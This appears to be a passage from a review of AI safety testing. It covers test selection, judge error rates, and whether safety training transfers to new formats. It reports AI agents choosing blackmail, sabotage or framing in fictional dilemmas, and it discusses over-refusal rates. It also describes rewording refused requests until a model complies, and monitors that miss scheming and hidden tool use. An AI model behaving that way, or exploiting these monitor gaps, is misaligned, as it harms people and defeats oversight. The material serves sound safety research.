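Selecting by four-way combinations found only slightly more failures than random selection, and one model, Qwen 3-8B, accounts for most of the difference. Search found far more than either. Random selection had the most varied failures when equal samples were compared. The full set of 207 failures from the basic search might still include more types than the 77 from random selection, but the table doesn't show whether it does.

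The result was different for an open-source car assistant, whose failures were mostly wrong or missing actions. Four-way selection found 2.3 times as many failures as random selection, but in equal samples it covered 28% of the failure types, compared with 54% for random selection.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, though it concerns ordinary errors in answering questions about images. Wan and Wang changed each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, with four strengths for each change. They tested all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions. In one example, a model correctly answered "Black" when only the image was blurred or only the question contained look-alike characters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were present.

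Wan and Wang kept the questions that a model answered correctly under every single change. For the two Qwen models, between 26% and 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. The researchers could then calculate how many of the vulnerable questions each method would have found with 25 tests per question:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found |
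|---|---|
| Covering arrays for all pairs of factor values | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models first | about 80% |

The covering arrays covered every pair with 25 tests, the fewest possible here, but still missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions. Many of their tests used weak changes that rarely cause errors. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing doesn't predict how combined factors affect a model. Testing only the strongest changes also misses failures, since 11–14% of the questions that passed all 25 of those tests failed under some other combination.

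On this evidence, a coverage score is most useful for showing which combinations nobody has tried. A tester who wants to find as many failures as possible on a fixed budget should start with combinations that broke other models, or use a search method, and then use the coverage list to find those still untested.

### Testing what developers claim

Testers can also take their list of cases from the developer's own statements. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) did this in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, using the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and how the model behaved. The researchers found 56 safety claims about self-harm, violence and bias, but only 29 could be tested by prompting the model. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behavior, evaluation procedures that outsiders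 can't repeat, or a single component such as a filter.

Three researchers then checked whether any of 97 suitable requests from SORRY-Bench would test each of the 29 claims. They found a relevant request for only 17 claims, although the benchmark has requests in all three areas. Claims about the same harm can need different tests. If a card says that a model occasionally complies with extreme requests, for example, compliance supports the claim.

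Refusal was the right behavior to test for 11 claims, and the benchmark had suitable requests for 9 of them. The researchers' program reworded the requests in seven ways, including synonyms, paraphrases, changes between first and third person, and swaps of one ethnic or religious group for another. Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. Among 1,836 reworded requests, the researchers confirmed 19 cases in which a model complied after refusing the original. These cases contradicted 6 of the 9 claims.

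That last figure depends on how one reads the claims. One of the six comes from a test of bias in question answering, where Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes declines questions it could answer but that this doesn't produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. The researchers' counterexample was a list of offensive terms for one ethnic group, which the model supplied after refusing a similar request about another. The model was inconsistent, but Anthropic could reasonably reply that its claim was about something else. The three researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict.

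### Errors by the automatic judge

Moshood and colleagues' automatic judges flagged 312 cases of compliance, but only 19 remained after people checked them. In 159 cases, the rewording had changed the harmful intent of the request, so the model may have been right to answer. In many others, the model hadn't really complied. Rewording preserved the harmful intent in 89% of a separate sample of 150 requests, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. A rewording that accidentally makes a request harmless also makes the model more likely to answer it, so faulty test cases are more common among the apparent failures. Repeating the tests doesn't remove these faulty cases, because about 80% of the flagged requests received a compliant label again each time.

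Like mistakes in an answer key, judge errors matter more as models improve. Ugarte and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as a judge on 353 safe and 353 unsafe answers. It flagged 90% of the unsafe answers and 2.4% of the safe ones. If those rates held elsewhere, the share of flagged answers that are really unsafe would be:

| Answers that are unsafe | Flagged answers that are unsafe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
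| 10% | 80% |
| 1% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

The rates vary with the kind of answer, since a plain refusal is easy to recognize. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, sent 10,080 ASTRAL requests to a pre-release version of o3-mini. The judge flagged 122 answers, and people confirmed 79 (65%). They also confirmed 8 of the 29 answers the judge had labelled unknown, for a total of 87. Some of these judgments depended on local convention. For example, the researchers, who work in Spain, discussed an answer that gave arguments for civilian use of firearms, and noted that people in other countries might find it unremarkable.

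False alarms could also change the comparison of search methods. A two-hour run by Sorokin and colleagues had about 900 tests. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, 900 safe answers would produce about 22 apparent failures, and random selection found only 21 each for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. Sorokin and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose false-alarm rate may differ, but small gaps between methods on the safest models mean little. False alarms may affect the search methods more than random selection, because the search methods keep altering requests the judge scores as unsafe, including those it scores wrongly.

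Missed failures are harder to estimate because people usually read only the flagged answers. In the o3-mini test, nobody checked the 9,929 results that the judge labeled safe. OpenAI's system had blocked 4,491 of the requests before the model could answer, which leaves 5,438 unread answers. If someone read 299 of them at random and found no failures, up to 1% of the 5,438 could be unsafe at 95% confidence. That is about 54 answers, compared with the 87 unsafe answers that Arrieta and colleagues confirmed.

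## Whether safety training on chosen formats extends to other formats

When a speech system misreads a date format, its developer can write examples of that format and retrain the system. A language model's developer can do the same after a tester finds that the model answers a harmful request written in an unusual format. The retraining is much more useful if it also changes how the model handles formats for which nobody has written examples.

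### Why dates are the easier case

Dates vary in a limited number of ways, so a designer can list the factors and cover their combinations with a few dozen cases. Nobody can list every form a harmful request might take, because people can write one in any language or tone, or put it inside a story, and they keep finding new ways to disguise it.

Unlike callers to a telephone system, some users of a chat model look for gaps. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 190 of 200 known wordings. A person who picks a wording at random gets a harmful answer 5% of the time. A person who tries the wordings one after another needs (200 + 1)/(10 + 1), or about 18, attempts on average to find one of the ten gaps. If the developer closes nine of them, the first person's success rate falls to 0.5%, but the second person still succeeds after about 100 attempts on average. Needing that many attempts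 is a real obstacle, especially if the developer notices a hundred refused requests from one account, but the second person can also try wordings outside the 200.

Seeded examples also need a right answer, but people disagree about the right answer to some requests. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested guard models, which flag unsafe content in conversations, on rules that differ between applications. For example, a game may allow slurs, and legal or film work may allow graphic descriptions. A developer who labels such examples by a single standard will train the model to give wrong answers for some customers.

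A format can also be new in several ways. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, distinguish five, to which the last column adds an equivalent for dates:

| What is new | Safety example | Equivalent for dates |
|---|---|---|
| The whole kind of input | training on single requests, then testing on records of an AI agent's actions | training on sentences, then testing on tables |
| The layout | a familiar kind of record in a different log format | a new separator |
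| The rule to apply | a policy supplied along with the input | an instruction to read dates day first |
| The combination | familiar features that never appeared together | Thai digits with dots, each seen only separately |
| The content | a new kind of harm | an expression that is not a date at all |

Training on chosen formats could plausibly help with a new layout or combination and do nothing for a new kind of harm.

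### How to test for transfer

A held-out format is one that the researchers leave out of training on purpose. A good experiment would go like this:

1. Write harmful requests in ten formats, and harmless requests in the same ten.
2. Train a model on eight of the formats.
3. Train a control model on the same number of examples, all in the most common format.
4. Test both models on the other two formats, with harmful and harmless requests.
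5. Repeat with different formats held out, because two of them may happen to resemble the rest.

The experiment needs harmless requests too, because a model that refuses anything in a strange format will do very well on the harmful ones. Youden's index, a standard measure, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses. It is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. Coverage scores such as those of ASTRAL and RACC can't replace this experiment, because they describe the requests in a test set rather than what a model learned in training.

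None of the studies below runs the whole experiment, but each covers part of it.

### The same harm in a new format

Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety data sets and presented each in up to five formats: a user's request, an assistant's reply, a longer conversation, a log of one AI agent using software tools, and a log of several agents working together. They used the resulting 8,482 examples to fine-tune a guard model with 600 million parameters that already handled requests and replies.

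They then tested it on three benchmarks with new layouts or rules. The average F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, rose from 23.6 to 68.7. About 32 of those 45 points came from ordinary training on the examples. The rest came from two additions, mainly a training objective that makes the model's internal representations of the same case more similar across formats.

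To find out which formats mattered, Pham and colleagues removed them from the training data one at a time:

| Format removed | ATBench (agent logs) | PolicyGuardBench (agent logs with a stated rule) | DynaBench (interactions with a stated rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| User requests | 66.23 | 64.71 | 74.71 |
| Assistant replies | 66.01 | 64.54 | 74.84 |
| Conversations | 66.32 | 64.44 | 74.79 |
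| Single-agent logs | 62.35 | 60.45 | 73.80 |
| Multi-agent logs | 63.13 | 63.23 | 73.78 |

Removing the single-agent logs lowered scores by about four points on the two benchmarks made of agent logs and by one point on the third. Removing requests, replies or conversations lowered scores by less than half a point on every benchmark. The formats closest to the test therefore mattered most, though the single-agent logs were also nearly half of the training examples, so part of the loss may come from having less data. The model was also still trained on the multi-agent logs, which are similar. Removing both kinds of log would show much more clearly how far training on the other formats carries over.

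The scores also don't show whether the new model over-refuses, because a guard model that flagged everything would still have an F1 score of 66.7 on a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. At least on eight standard tests of requests and replies, the new model scored only 0.35 points lower on average than the original.

In a further experiment, Pham and colleagues added training examples with stated rules, generated from the training part of PolicyGuardBench. The score rose by 5.5 points on that benchmark but by only 0.4 on DynaBench, which also has stated rules.

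### Trick questions as safety training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, used training data much less similar to the test. They trained three language models on 72,000 examples based on trick questions from a Chinese online forum. One question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance makes walking seem sensible. A frozen copy of each model received notes explaining the trick, and the model in training learned to match the copy's word choices without seeing the notes.

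Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 5,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests and half sensitive but harmless ones. The three safety tests disguise the harmful request, which none of these examples did. The table averages the results over the three models, with over-refusal measured on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Training | Harmful or doubtful answers to the safety tests | Harmless prompts refused |
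|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 4.3% |
| Trick questions | 52.8% | 2.8% |
| Safety examples | 53.3% | 6.9% |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 41.4% | 8.5% |

Training on trick questions alone reduced harmful answers about as much as training on safety examples did, and over-refusal fell. The trick questions helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. Combining the two kinds of training worked best, but each model then refused two to five more of the 250 harmless prompts than after safety examples alone.

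Wang and colleagues trained each model once and did not train a control model on 72,000 ordinary questions, so some of the benefit may come from the training method or the extra training. The trick questions include 681 about safety, and nobody has tested the method without them. Two of the models scored about five and seven percentage points lower on a programming test after training on the trick questions.

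A second experiment used a stronger safety method that trains models to check answers for harm. Starting from the models trained on trick questions lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 17.4% to 15.1%, and over-refusal from 4.2% to 3.1%. Results improved in seven of the nine combinations, but the rate of harmful answers rose by 6.5 points in one.

Wang and colleagues also worked out when such transfer should occur. They split an input into its meaning and its surface features, such as wording and framing. A disguise changes the surface but not the meaning, so a safe model's internal representation of the request should barely move. In a simplified linear model, they show that the average movement is at most

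ρ [ (cos α / κ) √(*E*/μ) + *L* sin α ]

Here ρ is how much the disguise changes the surface features, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of surface change that appeared in training. *E* is the model's remaining error on the training task, κ is how strongly training varied the kind of surface change it varied least, and μ is the minimum variation in meaning within each type of trick. *L* is the model's sensitivity to kinds of surface change that never appeared in training.

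When the disguise fully resembles the training data, α is zero and only the first term remains, which better training can shrink. At 90 degrees, the disguise has nothing in common with the training data and only ρ*L* remains, which the training does not control. At 30 degrees, half of ρ*L* remains. The formula matches what one would expect of dates, where training on new separators teaches a model little about a new digit script. Wang and colleagues did not measure these quantities in their models, so the formula explains the idea of transfer but can't predict how much of it a developer will get.

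### Kinds of failure left out of training

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested guard models on whole kinds of misbehavior left out of their training. Existing guard models have already seen most known failures, so the group trained its own on about 85,000 conversations and checked that seven kinds of failure were missing from that data. They set each guard model's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, then counted how many unsafe conversations it caught.

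They also tried adding two detectors of unfamiliar input. One measures how improbable a conversation is under a language model trained on safe conversations. The other measures how far the guard model's internal activations are from those for safe training conversations.

| Unsafe conversations | Caught by the guard model | Caught with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% |
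| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Disguised harmful requests | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The averages for the seven held-out kinds are 31.3% and 39.2%. The published averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, also include the familiar kind. The guard model did well on controlling behavior, which probably resembles the harmful replies in its training data, and missed nearly everything that involved tools or code.

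Feng and colleagues then tested whether more varied training data would solve the problem. For each kind of failure, they trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six kinds. That model could do better just because one of the six resembles the held-out kind, as the two kinds of tool deception resemble each other. So they also trained six models, each on the original data plus one of the six kinds, and counted every conversation that at least one of them flagged. If the model trained on all six kinds catches more than these six models combined, variety itself must be helping.

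The single model trained on varied data caught far more cases of scheming and hidden tool use than the six models did together. The results were similar for most other kinds of behavior, and Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone. However, the comparison slightly disadvantages the single model, which may flag only 1% of safe conversations. The six models may each flag 1%, and so up to 6% together. At equal false alarm rates, varied data might also have helped with some of the kinds that showed no gain.

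The group also tested 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, a rare input format. The guard model flagged none of them, but adding the activation-based detector raised the share flagged to 98.4%. Including 20 harmless Swahili conversations in the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% without lowering the share of unsafe conversations it caught. That was still well above the 1% false alarm rate for familiar conversations, and another unfamiliar language would presumably need its own examples. The test contained no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the guard model may have scored perfectly only because it flags nothing in that language.

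### Rare violations with harmless twins

A developer can also add examples of failures that existing data rarely contains. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this for a monitor that checks each action an AI agent proposes and decides whether to let it continue, ask a question or stop it. They sorted violations by what went wrong (12 categories), the agent's error (10), the harm (10) and the source of the pressure (8). They then had GPT-5.6 write 512 new violations, 184 for categories with too few examples and 328 to target the monitor's mistakes.

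Each violation is paired with a harmless record that has the same goal and history but differs in one element, such as a permission or the recipient of a message. For example, the agent might send a customer's file to an authorized colleague in one record and to someone outside the company in the other. A monitor can't tell the two apart by topic or tone, so it has to evaluate the action itself. This should protect against over-refusal, just as a speech model needs examples of both section numbers and dotted dates so that it doesn't confuse them.

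The new pairs made some rare categories a larger share of the violations: errors in reporting grew to 7.9 times their previous share, and pressure from an agent's stored memory to 2.7 times. Environmental harm remained almost uncovered. Gu and colleagues found that the monitor trained with these pairs missed fewer violations and stopped fewer safe runs than one trained without them, on five benchmarks that contain none of the new examples.

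That is evidence of transfer to other data, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. The 1,024 added records would be about a third of the data in the main training stage, and there was no control with the same number of ordinary records. The benchmark results are also overall scores, which don't show whether the gain came from the rare categories.

In another experiment in the study, training a monitor with feedback that explained only violations lowered the share of safe runs it left alone from 79.1% to 77.1%. When Gu and colleagues added rules drawn from the monitor's own false alarms, the share rose to 80.0%, so the finished monitor still interrupted one safe run in five.

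### Five hundred examples

Sreedhar and colleagues used a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain why each conversation is harmful or harmless, then trained guard models on these explanations. A model trained on 500 random examples, repeated 50 times, had an average F1 score of 0.828 on standard safety tests, compared with 0.841 for the same model trained on the full data set.

This sounds as if variety hardly matters, but the same model scored 0.774 before any safety training. The 500 examples therefore provided about four fifths of the gain available from the full set. The number of repetitions also matters a great deal:

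| Random examples | Passes over the data | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.840 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.828 |

Training five times on 5,000 examples raised the score by only 0.012 over training 50 times on 500 examples, which takes the same amount of computation.

The result shows that a guard model can learn an existing standard from little data. It doesn't show that 500 examples in chosen formats would protect against other formats, because the examples were a random sample and the study didn't hold out any format. Choosing examples more carefully made little difference in this study. Sreedhar and colleagues found the examples that a trained guard model classified correctly in only two or three of four attempts, and trained on extra copies of them. The score rose from 0.841 to 0.848, an increase not much larger than the variation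 between repeated runs of the same test.

Conversations that teach a model to notice when a user strays from permitted topics helped more with unfamiliar rules. When the group added them, the average score on custom policies rose from 0.871 to 0.893. These conversations give practice in applying a rule that changes from one example to the next, which the custom policies also require, though like trick questions they are not mainly about safety.

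### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows the largest difference between improving a test result and changing behavior more widely. The Anthropic study used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of the tests.

The group had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI avoided the wrongdoing, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then changed the responses so that the AI explained its values while declining, and the rate fell to about 3%. With roughly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

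Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and asks for advice improved test results, even though these conversations looked quite different from the test and gave the AI nothing to gain and no tools to misuse. About 3 million tokens of them had the same effect on the test as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The conversations also led to better results on a separate automated audit for other misbehavior, whereas training on test-like cases improved test results but not the held-out audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on test-like cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training.

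The quality of the reasons seems to matter most. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice conversations to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. The misbehavior rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. Skipping another step, which improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%. In a separate set of tests, training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. None of these stories was written to match the test.

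A smaller study of over-refusal is consistent with this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced a stock refusal sentence in the training data with 15 differently worded ones, keeping the explanation that followed. The models then answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful. Models trained on the explanations alone did better still. The experiment varied the wording of answers, not requests, so it applies only indirectly to input formats.

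Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehavior in these experiments, not how often the models refused harmless requests, so the results don't show whether training on reasons avoids over-refusal. The tests also used only one company's models and methods.

### The arguments for and against covering formats

Kutasov and colleagues attributed Claude's failures to the safety training for Claude 4, which had consisted almost entirely of chats, without any tool use. The model behaved well in chats but badly in a format it hadn't been trained on. Its behavior also depended on surface details, such as the name of the AI in the dilemma. It misbehaved more when that name was not Claude.

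Part of the remedy was to cover more formats. The group took existing training requests, attached descriptions of tools the model never needed, and made the accompanying instructions more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, yet the model improved faster on the dilemmas. The improvement was small, but the change was easy to make. Together with the experiments on agent logs and Swahili, this suggests that a developer who knows about a missing format should add it. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) reports that adding examples of a missed phrasing also restored refusals, though it increased over-refusal somewhat.

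These repairs cover only the listed formats, and the next attacker can use a format outside the list. But many people who write in unusual formats are not attackers. They may use a regional dialect or a language that is rare in the training data, and they need a model that neither refuses their harmless requests nor gives them dangerous answers. The comparison with speech systems holds quite well for them, because they aren't searching for a gap. Closing known gaps also makes attacks harder, since attackers are likely to try published wordings first.

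A more serious objection is that fixing failures on every format testers find can hide the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test lowers the measured rate of misbehavior but not misbehavior in general, which makes what remains harder to detect. A speech developer faces a milder version of this problem, because a model that has learned all the listed date formats can fail on the others in only a limited number of ways.

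Developers usually address this by keeping some formats out of training permanently and using them only for testing. This works as long as the developer doesn't train on a held-out format after the model fails on it. Each time that happens, the developer needs a new format that differs from everything in the training data. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by building their own restricted training set, which is practical for research but not for a commercial model whose developer wants to train on every known failure.

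Kutasov and colleagues found that combining principles with demonstrations of good behavior worked best, and that the gains from varied environments added to the gains from documents about the constitution. These results are evidence against training only on reasons and principles. Their dilemmas also test what a model does when tempted by its own goal, not how it responds to a person who rewords a request repeatedly until it complies. Until someone tests that, a developer has no good reason to stop adding the formats that such people are known to use.
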